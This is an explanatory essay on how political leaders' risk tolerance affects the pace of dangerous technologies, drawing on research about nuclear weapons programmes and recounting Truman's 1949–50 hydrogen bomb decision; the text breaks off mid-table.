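# Political leaders' risk tolerance and the control of dangerous new technologies

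## What a leader's risk tolerance is and how it can change the pace of a technology

Since the 1940s, presidents, party leaders and prime ministers have had to decide how fast their countries should develop technologies that could do great harm. The hydrogen bomb and biological weapons came first. Recombinant DNA, made by joining DNA from different organisms, became the basis of genetic engineering in the 1970s. Then came gain-of-function research and heritable genome editing. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the disputed kind makes a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that descendants inherit the change. The latest is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

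People often explain a leader's decision about a dangerous technology by calling him reckless or cautious, which conflates four things. Risk tolerance, strictly, is his preference about how large a chance of serious loss to accept for a given gain, once he knows the chance. Risk perception is how likely and how bad he believes the loss to be. His time horizon is how far ahead he counts costs and benefits, often the length of his expected stay in office. The fourth is who bears the loss, which is not a trait of the leader. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) explains that some economists treat the risk of dangerous research as an external cost, one that no actor in the market pays. Part of that cost is the knowledge itself, such as a method for synthesising a highly infectious pathogen.

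In *Let Us Now Praise Great Men*, a defence of studying statesmen as causes of war and peace, Byman and Pollack (2001) offer separate hypotheses about leaders' taste for risk and their perception of it. They expect states with risk-tolerant leaders to cause more wars, and states whose leaders misread their chances to start wars and prolong them. In practice, taste and perception are hard to separate. Byman and Pollack's main illustration of risk tolerance contrasts Saddam Hussein, who attacked Iran and Kuwait, with Syria's Hafiz al-Asad, who preferred to work through proxies. But they sum up the contrast by writing that Saddam saw opportunities where Asad saw dangers, which sounds like a difference in perception.

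### A worked example

Suppose a project brings a sure gain of 10 now and a 5% chance of a loss of 400 in ten years. The expected loss is 20, so on average the country ends up 10 worse off. Three different leaders might approve it anyway.

| Who is judging | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The country, counting everything in full | 10 − 0.05 × 400 | −10 |
| A leader who counts later losses at a quarter | 10 − 0.25 × 0.05 × 400 | +5 |
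| A leader who believes the chance is 1% | 10 − 0.01 × 400 | +6 |
| A leader who feels a loss of 400 as if it were 150 | 10 − 0.05 × 150 | +2.5 |

Counting later losses at a quarter of their value amounts to a discount rate of about 15% a year, so it is less extreme than it may look. A leader would also count them this way if he cared only about disasters that happen while he is in office and gave himself one chance in four of still being there. The leader in the last row may like taking risks, or most of the 400 may fall on people whose losses he does not count.

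The three leaders sign the same order and look alike to an outside observer, but each needs a different remedy. A better estimate of the danger would change the mind of the leader who believes the risk is 1%, but not the other two, who already accept that it is 5%. The leader with the short horizon needs a way to feel the later loss now, or the decision has to go to people who will be around longer. If the leader has a taste for gambles, somebody else needs the power to refuse. If the problem is that other people would bear the harm, a charge might work. Nathan and Hyams describe proposals to tax or limit certain kinds of research so that the people who do it bear the cost.

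The effects of these causes also multiply. Suppose a leader has a mild form of each. He weighs later losses at three quarters, puts the chance of loss at 4%, and feels a loss of 400 as 300. Any one of these alone leaves the project's value at −5 or −6, but together they raise it to +1 and he approves, so a historian who looks for a single trait that explains the decision may not find one.

A leader can also err by being too cautious. If the true chance were 2%, the country would expect to gain 2, but a leader who felt the loss as 600 would still refuse. His refusal may not be a mistake, however, since a country may reasonably give a ruinous loss more weight than is proportional to its size.

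### What a leader can actually do

Temperament changes the pace of a technology only through some act of government. The main levers are these:

- Money. A leader can fund the work, cut it off, or hurry it with a crash programme. This works fastest where the state is the only buyer.
- Permission. He can license the work or forbid it, or order a moratorium, which is a halt to a kind of work, usually for a set time or until people meet certain conditions.
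- Secrecy. Classification keeps knowledge from rivals and also keeps critics out of the room. It has an awkward side effect: rivals cannot copy restraint that they cannot see.
- Choice of advisers, which largely settles whose estimate of the danger reaches him.
- Abolition of a review. A review board is a standing body that examines risky work before it goes ahead, with power either to advise or to refuse. A leader who created one, or inherited it, can often close it.
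- Agreement with rivals. This may take the form of a treaty or of an international norm, a shared expectation among states about what they do not do, whether or not a treaty states it. Either is sturdier with verification, the means by which one party can check that another keeps its word.

Some of these decisions are much easier to reverse than others. A government can restore a budget the year after cutting it, but can't withdraw a method from public knowledge after it has been published. Leaders also don't make these decisions alone. One person Nathan and Hyams interviewed had persuaded a congressional staffer to change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to ethics research. He said the member of Congress neither cared about the issue nor understood it.

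### What pushes leaders towards speed or caution

The best-known measurement of what voters reward comes from natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending with presidential votes in American counties over the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They tracked changes within each county and allowed for nationwide swings. They found that the incumbent party gained votes from relief spending. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. They detected no gain from preparedness spending, although they estimated that each dollar of it prevented $7.37 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in all. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.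 The $15 estimate is an average over projects the government chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra accept that the next project would probably save less.

The paper's own checks give little support to short-sightedness as the cause, despite the word "myopic" in its title. Preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term earned no more votes than longer ones. Relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years. Voters responded to relief paid directly to individuals, but not to relief that bought shared goods such as debris removal. The result is therefore stronger evidence that shared benefits win few votes than that voters are short-sighted.

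Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, doubt that voters are indifferent to disaster prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would prioritize prevention over relief and 20% would do the opposite. Strong majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also favored prevention. Hearing opposing arguments changed support for either priority only slightly. The sample was not random, and some of the evidence concerns hypothetical governors, but the researchers also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

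Both findings can be true, since a voter may want prevention and never learn which president funded it, as Gilens and colleagues suggest. They also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Short has since told officials, in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties and is clearly explained. But a leader acts on the votes he expects, so a mistaken belief about voters affects his incentives as much as a true one. The problem is probably worse with new technologies, because voters have little experience to judge by. Almost every American county has seen a damaging storm or flood, but most of the disasters that people fear from these technologies have never happened.

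Prestige is a second incentive, and seeking it can be rational. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that states seek prestige, sometimes against their material interest, because influencing others through a good image takes fairly few resources. Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo recount the argument in the roundtable on his work that opens with Gavin's *Introduction*. A leader gets immediate, personal credit for a spectacular first but not for an accident his caution prevented, because the public never sees that accident.

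Fear of a rival changes the calculation itself. In a technology race, each side gains by being first and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a rival will certainly run the same project, with a 5% chance of a disaster that causes this country a loss of 400, whoever is responsible. Refusing to join now has an expected value of −20 for the country. If joining adds no further danger, the country also gets its 10 and ends up at −10, so joining is better. If the second project brings its own separate 5% chance of disaster, joining leaves the country at −29, so refusing is better. Even when a leader is right that the rival will go ahead anyway, the choice still depends on how much danger joining adds. Much of the argument about racing is over which of these cases is closer to the truth, a question that formal race models examine further.

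The last incentive is fear of losing office. It shortens a leader's time horizon, as explained above, and may also change their appetite for risk. Byman and Pollack cite research on decision-making in which people who want to keep their political position or recover sunk costs tend towards risky behaviour. Leaders can face this pressure without elections too. In a personalist regime, a dictatorship in which one person rather than a party or an army controls appointments and policy, a ruler may expect to stay for decades and so have reason to look far ahead, but he also has fewer people around him who can say no.

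### How policymakers see catastrophic risk

Unlike most researchers, Nathan and Hyams asked the people involved. From late 2019 into 2020, they held long interviews with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, including officials of the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and people from companies and civil society. They found the interviewees through contacts and referrals. The group included no head of government, and they do not claim it is representative.

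Most of these people thought existing arrangements were inadequate, and several expected them to improve only after a disaster. In early 2020, a United Nations policy lead on health security said of pandemics, "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". In late 2019, a government adviser had predicted that the world would see the need for pandemic preparation only after a pandemic, just as the United States had seen the need for homeland security only after the attacks of September 2001.

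The interviewees attributed this mostly to incentives and attention. An epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to secure steady funding because emergencies count as unpredictable events outside the ordinary budget. Another interviewee said that finance ministries ask for the return on "preparedness", a word with no standard definition in budgeting. A former government researcher compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no time to think beyond the next task. One interviewee reported that talk of global catastrophic risk scares senior leaders, who respond better to the phrase "tail end risk mitigation".

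Nathan and Hyams sorted the obstacles by level. They listed short-term incentives and neglect inside institutions, economic and strategic competition between states, and no new obstacle at the level of individuals. This is only weak evidence against explanations based on leaders' temperament, because officials like those interviewed see the workings of government every day but seldom see its head, and the interviewers asked about governance in general rather than any one leader's decision.

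### The structural objection

Some scholars of international relations would say that leaders hardly matter. Kenneth Waltz, in *Man, the State, and War* (1959), sorted explanations of war into three "images", which place its causes in the nature of individuals, the internal organisation of states, and the position of states in a world with no authority above them. He put most weight on the last. On this view, a state whose rival may be building a terrible weapon will build it too, whoever is in charge, and the armed services, laboratories and legislature at home narrow the choice further. The leader's temperament would then affect little beyond how the decision is announced.

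Waltz argued that human nature, his "first image", cannot explain war because it is constant while war comes and goes. Byman and Pollack answer that personalities vary a great deal, and that this variation may explain why war does too. Jervis pointed out that people facing the same danger disagree about it. Churchill warned about Germany soon after Hitler took power, while Chamberlain did not reach similar conclusions until March 1939. Margaret Hermann and Joe Hagan, in a passage that Juliet Kaarbo quotes, add that constraints affect policy through leaders' perceptions of them. The pressure a rival's programme puts on a president therefore depends on how he perceives it.

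These replies show that leaders can matter, but not that they did in any given case. Jervis, who had studied how statesmen think for decades, was doubtful when he returned to the question in *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?* (2013). According to Casler and Yarhi-Milo, he reviewed the American presidents since the Cold War and concluded that nobody can clearly infer that their individual differences played a large role in foreign policy. Scholars still disagree over whether Al Gore would have invaded Iraq. Byman and Pollack concede that they drew their hypothesis about risk tolerance mostly from cases of war and so may have missed risk-tolerant leaders who stayed at peace.

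Individual leaders should matter most where power is concentrated, where institutions are in conflict, and in times of great change. A new technology often meets the last condition, because the agencies and rules that would normally constrain a leader do not yet exist. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees similarly observed from experience that it is rarely possible to make a difference once political positions are fixed.

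A case answers the structural objection only if it shows that the leader had a real choice. The best sign is that informed people close to the leader, looking at the same rival and the same evidence, recommended a different policy that the government could have carried out. There should also be a plausible alternative leader, such as a predecessor or a defeated opponent, who would probably have decided differently. The decision must have changed the pace of the work, and the change must have lasted, since a rival's advance or a stubborn bureaucracy can restore the old pace within a year or two.

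Even then, the cause may be an incentive that anyone in that office would have felt. To attribute the decision to temperament, one needs evidence from outside the decision. Otherwise the argument is circular, because one infers the leader's taste for risk from the same gamble it is supposed to explain. Byman and Pollack suggest looking at how the leader behaved in similar circumstances before coming to power. Statistical studies of many leaders use much the same idea.

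## What the data show about leaders and nuclear weapons programmes

### Whether leaders matter at all

A leader's effect on a country is hard to measure because leaders come and go for reasons connected with how their countries are doing. A slump can bring down a government, and the next leader then gets credit for the recovery. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of a heart attack or plane crash has little to do with the previous year's growth rate. Their data covered 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. They excluded assassinations, which may have political causes, and studied 57 deaths.

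For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after, and tested whether it changed more, in either direction, than it usually did in that country. The variance of the change was 31% higher than normal. This can be converted into an effect per leader. The standard deviation of yearly growth in these countries is 6 percentage points, so the variance is 36. Dividing by five years and multiplying by 0.31 gives about 2.2, and the square root of that is 1.5. So a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth every year. This assumes that a leader's successor is no more like him than anyone else would be. If successors tend to resemble the leaders they replace, the true effect is larger.

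Jones and Olken found that economic growth shifted after the deaths of 29 autocrats, but they detected no shift after the deaths of 22 democratic leaders. Among the autocrats, the shift was strong in countries without political parties and undetectable in countries with them, although these groups contained only 9 and 15 leaders. They also found no unusual change in armed conflict, but conflicts are rare enough that so few deaths might not reveal an effect.

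Luck can also make a leader look important, because any trend that lasts several years will make whoever is in office at the time look good or bad. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) shuffled the terms of American mayors at random, so that the names no longer matched who was in office. The mayors still appeared to explain 61% of the variation in employment.

Berry and Fowler therefore compare the real order of leaders' terms with shuffled orders. Suppose a country grows by 2%, 2% and 5% in successive years, with leader A in charge for the first two years and leader B for the third. Differences between the leaders account for all of the variation in growth. In the only other possible order, B governs first and A gets one year of 2% and one of 5%, so differences between the leaders account for only a quarter of the variation. One country is not enough to show that leaders matter,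 because the real order would account for more of the variation half the time by chance. Across many countries, it should consistently account for more only if leaders matter.

Berry and Fowler applied this test to national leaders and economic growth from 1876 to 2010. Leaders accounted for 27.5% of the variation in the real data and an average of 24.4% in 1,000 shuffles, only three of which gave a higher figure than the real data. Using simulations, they infer from this small gap that differences between leaders explain about 24% of the variation in growth within countries. Their estimate of the effect of a better leader is again about 1.5 percentage points a year. They too found little sign of this effect in democracies, but point out that elections may produce leaders of similar quality, in which case replacing one of them with a random person could still make a difference.

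In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings tried to estimate individual leaders' contributions to economic growth. They report that few leaders have a statistically significant effect, that those who do are no more common in dictatorships than in democracies, and that many of them are surprises. Average growth during a leader's time in office is largely useless as a guide to his contribution. Leaders can therefore matter as a group even when nobody can show that a particular one did, which is a reason for caution when studying a single decision such as Truman's on the hydrogen bomb. Growth is a demanding test, however, because a leader controls an economy much less directly than he controls an order to start a weapons programme.

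### Former rebels and the bomb

Most research linking leaders' traits to a dangerous technology is about nuclear weapons. *When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2013) tested whether former rebels are more likely to seek them. It defines a former rebel as a leader who, before taking office, took part in activities meant to overthrow a government. This includes unarmed rebels such as Nehru, armed rebels such as Castro, and people who fought a foreign occupier or a colonial power, such as Charles de Gaulle and David Ben-Gurion.

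The sample contains 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000, and each observation is a leader-year, meaning one leader in one year. A leader counts as pursuing the bomb in any year he is actively trying to build one, and a country leaves the sample once it has succeeded. Leaders pursued the bomb in about 3% of leader-years. Of the 41 leaders who did so, 29 were former rebels, although former rebels account for only about 36% of leader-years.

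Fuhrmann and Horowitz's main model gives a former rebel about a 25% chance of pursuing the bomb in a given year, compared with about 4% for a leader who is otherwise the same. That makes the former rebel 6.4 times as likely, an increase of 542%. Both percentages are higher than real ones would be, because the calculation assumes a leader who has not yet spent any time in power without a nuclear programme, and leaders who start programmes tend to do so early. The ratio is smaller in the raw figures for the 1980s, at about four to one. Leaders with a rebel past were pursuing the bomb in 8.4% of their leader-years, and other leaders in 2.2%.

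Fuhrmann and Horowitz offer two reasons why former rebels would be more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Former rebels know how easily a government can fall, so they highly value a weapon that deters invasion and don't trust an ally's promise to defend them. They are also more willing to take risks, partly because cautious people seldom join rebellions, and partly because those who survive one and reach power have learned that gambles can pay off.

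This explanation mixes several of the causes that the worked example in the previous section kept apart. Distrust of allies makes the gain from a bomb look larger, which is unrelated to a taste for risk. Confidence learned from past success affects risk perception. Fuhrmann and Horowitz say Mao did not see his choices in office as risky, because similar ones had worked before. Only the cautious person's reluctance to join a rebellion is about risk tolerance. We cannot work out which of these causes moved a leader just from knowing whether he was once a rebel, so the finding is better evidence that backgrounds matter than that temperament does.

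The same circumstances might also produce both the rebel leader and the bomb programme. A country that has recently come through occupation, colonial rule or civil war has more former rebels to choose from and more reason to feel insecure. In France, seven heads of government pursued the bomb between 1954 and 1959, and all seven count as former rebels. Yugoslavia had another seven former rebels who pursued it. France and Yugoslavia, both occupied by the Axis powers in the Second World War, therefore account for almost half the former rebels on the list of leaders who sought the bomb.

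Fuhrmann and Horowitz checked for this in several ways. The result held when they allowed for recent civil wars, coups and the level of democracy, when they left out the French leaders, when they counted only the leaders who started programmes, and when they looked only at leaders who had come to power by regular means. In a stricter check, they compared leaders only with others from the same country, which removes the influence of anything permanent about the country, and the association remained. But this comparison can use only countries that pursued the bomb at some point, which cut the sample by 91%, to 621 leader-years. It also can't remove the influence of things that change over time, such as a nation's mood in the decade after a war.

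These checks don't add new cases. The 41 leaders governed only 16 countries, and more than half of them inherited an existing programme. The model's estimates for single countries also don't deserve much trust. It gives West Germany under Helmut Schmidt in 1974 a 28% chance of pursuing the bomb, and a 76% chance if a former rebel had been in his place. West Germany did not pursue one, which Fuhrmann and Horowitz attribute partly to its alliance with the United States.

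Another difficulty is that generals, scientists and finance ministers also influence whether a weapons programme goes ahead. A leader may therefore want a bomb but fail to get a programme, or inherit a programme he never wanted. *The Study of Leaders in Nuclear Proliferation and How to Reinvigorate It* recommends that researchers try to explain the leader's own attitude to the bomb instead of the state's behaviour. That would be a better test of temperament, although evidence of private attitudes is much harder to find in the historical record than evidence of a programme.

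### Rulers with nobody to stop them

Earlier studies found democracies and dictatorships almost equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. In *Making it Personal*, Way and Weeks (2012) argue that this comparison hides a large difference between personalist regimes, where one leader controls policy, and other dictatorships. Using data on types of dictatorship and several sets of dates for nuclear programmes, they find that personalist regimes are substantially more likely than any other kind of regime to pursue nuclear weapons.

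Their explanation rests on incentives that anyone in the ruler's position would face, so it doesn't require an unusual temperament. A bomb can deter foreign powers from removing him, which benefits him whether or not it makes the country safer. Way and Weeks note that North Korea sped up its programme after watching Saddam Hussein fall. The costs also matter less to such a ruler, because he needs fewer people's consent to keep spending money and enduring sanctions.

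In a model by Fuhrmann and Horowitz that includes both factors, a rebel past multiplies the odds of pursuit (the chance that a leader pursues the bomb divided by the chance that he doesn't) by about seven, and a personalist regime multiplies them by nearly three. The second estimate is less certain because it falls just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. A leader's background and the type of regime may therefore both matter. But the two often occur together, as they did with Saddam and Libya's Muammar Qaddafi, so there are few cases from which to estimate their separate effects.

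The political scientist Jacques Hymans looked at something closer to temperament. In a 2006 study of Argentina, Australia, France and India, which Fuhrmann and Horowitz summarise, he argued that a leader's idea of his nation's identity affects whether he will build the bomb. He found the most likely to build it are "oppositional nationalists", whose idea of the nation combines fear and pride. Fear would make going without a bomb seem more dangerous, and pride would make a leader less willing to rely on another country's bomb for protection. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that taking part in a rebellion may be one source of this outlook.

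Hymans's approach captures what leaders felt, which a yes-or-no code for rebel experience cannot. But it limited him to four countries, and judging how proud or fearful a leader is takes interpretation. That judgement has to rest on evidence from before the nuclear decision, or it becomes circular, as described earlier.

McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, is concerned with leaders of the newer nuclear powers, many of which are personalist regimes. She discusses four biases:

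- Overconfidence, which means being more confident than accurate.
- The planning fallacy. People underestimate how long their own projects will take, and tend to exaggerate the benefits and dismiss the costs.
- The illusion of validity, or trusting a prediction because the evidence for it makes a coherent story. In one experiment, people judged a nuclear war that followed a conflict between the Soviet Union and NATO to be more likely than a nuclear war from any cause at all, which is impossible.
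- The prominence effect. When people have to justify a decision, they let one value, usually security, override the rest.

Almost everyone has these biases, but McDermott argues that they do more damage in a personalist regime, because the ruler faces fewer institutions that would make him stop and think, and has chosen his advisers for loyalty. The first three biases are errors of risk perception, so a ruler with an ordinary tolerance for risk might still begin a weapons programme because he expected it to be quick, cheap and safe, and nobody around him dared to say otherwise.

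McDermott's article reviews existing research and makes an argument, but it offers no new data on rulers, and most of the experiments it draws on tested people who have never governed. She also cites some more closely related evidence, including Jeffrey Friedman's research on overconfidence among 2,000 national security officials and simulated war games in which more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Not all of her examples fit the contrast between personalist rulers and other leaders. Jimmy Carter, a democratically elected president, also excluded a dissenting adviser while planning the 1980 mission to rescue the American hostages in Iran. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, opposed the mission, and Carter began holding the decisive meetings when he knew Vance could not attend.

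She recommends that leaders consider why they might be wrong, listen to a devil's advocate and rehearse a checklist of questions before a crisis. She concedes that personalist leaders need these habits most but are the least likely to adopt them. Screening people for dangerous traits before they take office would not depend on the leader's cooperation, but it has its own problems.

### Wanting a bomb and building one

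All of this concerns which leaders want nuclear weapons, not how quickly they get them. Way and Weeks say they are asking whether countries pursue the bomb at all. They contrast this with later work by Hymans and by Alexander Montgomery on how "neo-patrimonialism" affects a state's ability to complete a nuclear project. A neo-patrimonial ruler governs through personal ties and favours instead of a working bureaucracy. Some personalist rulers govern like this, but others have an effective bureaucracy.

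The dates on Fuhrmann and Horowitz's list, which stops at 2000, show how much the pace varied:

| Country | Who was in charge | Years of pursuit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Stalin | 1945–48 | First test in 1949 |
| France | Seven heads of government | 1954–59 | First test in 1960 |
| China | Mao | 1956–63 | First test in 1964 |
| Iraq | Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, then Saddam Hussein | 1976–91 | No bomb |
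| Libya | Qaddafi | 1970–2000 | No bomb; gave up in 2003 |

Qaddafi wanted a nuclear bomb for three decades but never got one. The way he and Saddam held on to power probably helps explain why neither succeeded. According to Way and Weeks, personalist dictators use secret police and overlapping security organisations to spy on possible opponents. They may also reorganise whole institutions so that no rival can build a base in one, as Qaddafi did to great effect. Saddam often limited important offices to relatives and trusted cronies.

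These methods help a dictator stay in power, but they are very bad for running a laboratory. A bomb programme needs engineers who stay in their posts for years, lasting budgets, and somebody who will tell the ruler that a design has failed. McDermott observes that such rulers surround themselves with loyalists instead of competent technocrats. The arrangement that lets a ruler start a programme without consulting anyone can therefore prevent him from finishing it.

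Stalin's case shows that one-man rule need not have this effect. Way and Weeks class his Soviet Union as personalist but not neo-patrimonial, because it had a highly developed bureaucracy. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the end of the war, and France was almost as fast under a succession of short-lived governments. Pace seems to depend on whether the organisations under the leader work, which may have little to do with how badly he wants the weapon.

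Five countries cannot settle the point, though. The Soviet Union had far more industry and scientists than Libya, and it had spies inside the American project. Iraq's reactor was attacked from the air in 1981 and the country then lost the 1991 Gulf War, so nobody knows whether Saddam's organisation would have produced a bomb if left alone. France and China also started after others had shown that a bomb was possible.

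Slow programmes also distort the statistics. Because a country leaves Fuhrmann and Horowitz's sample when it gets the bomb, a leader who succeeds quickly adds only a few leader-years of pursuit, while one who keeps failing adds another each year. The Soviet programme that confronted Truman in 1949 contributes only four leader-years, whereas Qaddafi alone accounts for roughly a seventh of all the pursuit in the data. Fuhrmann and Horowitz recognised that if former rebels were worse at building bombs, they would appear keener to have them. When they counted each leader only once, a rebel past was associated with about four times the odds of pursuit, down from about eight times in the main model. The link was still unlikely to be due to chance, but long programmes may have accounted for part of its apparent strength.

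## Truman and the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

Statistics on leaders who sought a first nuclear weapon cannot cover the hydrogen bomb, because the United States and the Soviet Union already had atomic bombs when they raced to build it. The American decision, however, is unusually well documented. A board of eminent scientists advised against the weapon in October 1949, and President Harry Truman overruled them three months later.

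### Two kinds of bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium nuclei. The two that the United States dropped on Japan each exploded with the force of roughly 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT, or 15 to 20 kilotons. A hydrogen bomb, which officials in 1949 called "the Super", uses a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen whose nuclei release energy when they fuse. Nobody yet knew how to make this work, but if the fuel could be ignited, a designer could make the explosion bigger by adding more deuterium, which was cheap, until the bomb became too heavy to deliver.

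The General Advisory Committee (1949), the board of scientists that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, considered a weapon with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb but only 20 to 100 times the area of damage. Area grows more slowly than energy because a blast fills a volume. The distance it reaches grows with the cube root of its energy, and the area it destroys grows with the square of that distance. A bomb with 1,000 times the energy therefore reaches 10 times as far and destroys 100 times the area, whereas a thousand atomic bombs, well spread out, would destroy 1,000 times the area. The hydrogen bomb's military advantage was therefore not obvious, although a single one could destroy the largest city.

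### From the Soviet test to the seven-minute meeting

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York (1975) points out that most American atomic scientists had predicted a gap of four or five years. Most officials had forgotten the estimate or never heard it, and the news shocked them.

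On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to respond with an effort as large as the one that had produced the atomic bomb. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez soon campaigned for the same thing, as did Senator Brien McMahon, chair of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman had apparently not heard of the weapon until that month.

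Strauss asked the Commission to consult its advisers. Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. None of them would endorse a high-priority programme to build the Super, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing it within five years. They did recommend more work on fission bombs, especially for battlefield use, and supported research on "boosting", in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient.

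They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the weapon. They argued that its danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage and that it might become a weapon of genocide. In their view, American work on the Super would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and if the Soviets ever used theirs, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with atomic bombs. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example.

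The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, used stronger moral language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but favoured a more conditional policy. They wanted the president to declare the programme wrong and invite other nations to join a pledge not to build such weapons. Nobody could be sure that a design worked without testing it, and Fermi and Rabi thought existing instruments would probably detect a test, so the pledge would have had a form of verification without inspectors on Soviet soil.

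The Commission split too. In November its chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman a memorandum, *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, with the views of all five commissioners (Lilienthal, 1949). Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against building the weapon at that time. Smyth added that a refusal would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Kremlin secretly about arms control first, and to build the weapon if that failed. All five agreed that the Soviets could probably develop a Super about as quickly as the United States, and that the weapon might not greatly increase American power to retaliate by 1956.

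In a 1982 article in The New York Review of Books, McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the deliberations that followed. Truman gave the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. Their first meeting was so stormy that Acheson decided to negotiate with the other two separately. Meanwhile, supporters of the weapon lobbied the president directly. McMahon sent him a 5,000-word brief, and Johnson forwarded a paper in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff called a Soviet monopoly "intolerable". The chiefs did not ask for a crash programme, but they were determined not to fall behind. By 19 January Truman was persuaded, and he pressed Acheson for an early report because newspapers had begun to discuss the weapon.

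Acheson's draft recommended going ahead. He removed a paragraph deferring the decision on full development to satisfy Johnson, and added a general review of foreign and military policy to satisfy Lilienthal. That review became *NSC 68*, a famous National Security Council paper that argued for confronting the Soviet Union.

The three men took their recommendations to Truman on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. Truman cut short Lilienthal's statement of regret and asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and Truman said that in that case they had no choice. He did not read the supporting analysis. The account of this exchange comes from Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, Gordon Arneson, who probably heard it from Acheson.

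Truman's order was modest on paper. In his letter to Lilienthal (Papers of Harry S Truman, President's Secretary's Files), he told the Commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible and left the scale and pace of the work to the Commission and the Defense Department. In public, he announced only that the Commission would "continue its work" (Truman 1950, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*). The three-man committee had recognised that even a feasibility study might prejudge the larger decision. Within about five weeks, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

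### Why Truman said yes

Truman's decision was less hasty than the seven-minute meeting suggests. He had received the commissioners' memorandum in November and had largely made up his mind by 19 January. His habit of deciding quickly affected which options he considered more than how long he took. Bundy thinks Truman was right to build the weapon rather than renounce it alone, but faults him for relying on others to understand the problem for him. Bundy also regrets that nobody offered Truman a third choice, a ban on thermonuclear tests based on Fermi and Rabi's idea.

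The outline of that choice did reach the president. The commissioners' memorandum described Fermi and Rabi's condition in one sentence, set out Dean's plan for secret talks, and noted that the United States could probably detect a first Soviet test. But nobody connected these points or argued for them. According to Bundy, there is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate, and they did not press the idea themselves.

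Congress and the armed forces pressed Truman hard to approve the hydrogen bomb. He complained that the military was "blitzing" him into the decision, and McMahon hinted at trouble in Congress if he refused. The Communists had just taken China, and Truman's critics were asking who had lost it. Bundy argues that any president who renounced the weapon would have suffered the heaviest political damage if the Soviets had then built one. That incentive did not depend on Truman's character, since Thomas Dewey, the Republican he had beaten in 1948, would have faced the same Joint Chiefs and much the same Congress.

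The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed four days before the January meeting that he had passed secrets to the Soviet Union. His confession probably made little difference to Truman's decision that month, because Truman was already persuaded to pursue the hydrogen bomb, but it may have carried more weight in March.

The belief that the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb was decisive for Truman, and even Lilienthal and the other opponents on the Commission thought it probably could. His advisers disagreed about how much harm the United States would suffer if only the Soviets had the bomb. The Joint Chiefs thought the situation would be intolerable, while Oppenheimer's majority thought the atomic stockpile would be protection enough. Truman could not settle that dispute by asking whether the Soviets could build the bomb. As in the earlier example of a race,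 he did not ask how much the United States would gain by joining in or how much danger that would add.

In a 1989 interview, published as *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Johnson, 1990), Arneson recalled that Acheson talked at length with Conant, Oppenheimer and Lilienthal, who were on the other side, but they did not persuade him. Arneson said that he, Acheson and the two other State Department officials most involved all believed there was no real choice.

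The case therefore meets only part of the test for whether a leader mattered. Well-informed advisers with the same evidence recommended a different policy, and the government could have carried it out, but it is hard to name a plausible president who would have followed their advice. The decision also reveals little about Truman's risk tolerance, because either a cautious or a reckless president could have accepted the danger of an arms race, as he did, to avoid the danger of a Soviet monopoly.

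### Would waiting have been safe?

Truman's order clearly sped up the American programme. Scientists had worked on the theory for seven years at low priority, and 33 months after the order they successfully tested a device. Strauss believed the decision had come just in time. York disagreed, basing his case on the tests each side later carried out. The dates and yields below are York's, except the August 1953 figure, which comes from *The Soviet Response*, a history on the Atomic Archive website.

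| Date | Country | What it tested | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
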